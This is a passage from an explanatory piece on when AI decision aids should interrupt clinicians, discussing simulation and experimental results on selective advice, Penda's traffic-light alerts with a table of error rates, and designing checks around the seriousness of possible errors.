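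Steyvers and Mayer tested a related idea, an AI that chooses when to give advice, in a computer simulation with no human participants. Their simulated user was always right on familiar tasks and right 30% of the time on unfamiliar ones. In an illustrative run of 100 decisions, the user got 91% right when the AI chose when to give advice, 85% when it always gave advice and 77% when it never did. In a wider set of simulations with the same kind of user, the advantage over constant advice was only three percentage points (86.6% compared with 83.6%). When the user was right only 70% or 80% of the time on familiar tasks, constant advice was the best policy.

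The simulation also assumes that the AI is never wrong, so it supports interrupting people less often but can't show whether selective steps reduce over-reliance. Experiments with people are less encouraging. Neither Rastogi and colleagues' extra time when the AI was unsure nor Collins and colleagues' extra click made people noticeably more accurate overall.

Penda's alerts are the largest real-world test of selective interruption. When physicians rated the notes without seeing the tool's colours, their ratings only partly matched the colours, which shows how hard it is to get a reliable signal for when to interrupt.

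| Share of visits with an error, by the tool's final colour | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |
| Choice of tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |

For diagnosis and treatment, errors were much more common when the tool ended on red than on green, but the physicians still found errors in about a third of treatment plans with a green tick. For the choice of tests, the colour was unrelated to whether the decision was good.

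AI Consult's task is also easier than preventing over-reliance, because it looks for the clinician's mistakes. A system that shows a step only when the AI's advice is wrong has to detect errors the AI has just made. The AI's confidence is one possible signal, but the AI can be confident when it is wrong. A second model, like those behind the traffic light for doctors in Pakistan, may make the same mistake as the first.

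Choosing steps by the seriousness of a possible error avoids this problem, because the hospital doesn't need to know when the AI is wrong. It could require the doctor with the chest-pain patient to name any finding that doesn't fit the diagnosis whenever she orders an anti-clotting drug on an AI's advice. She would see the request even if the AI was highly confident. But if she orders such drugs several times a shift and the AI is nearly always right, the request could become as easy to ignore as the drug-interaction alerts.
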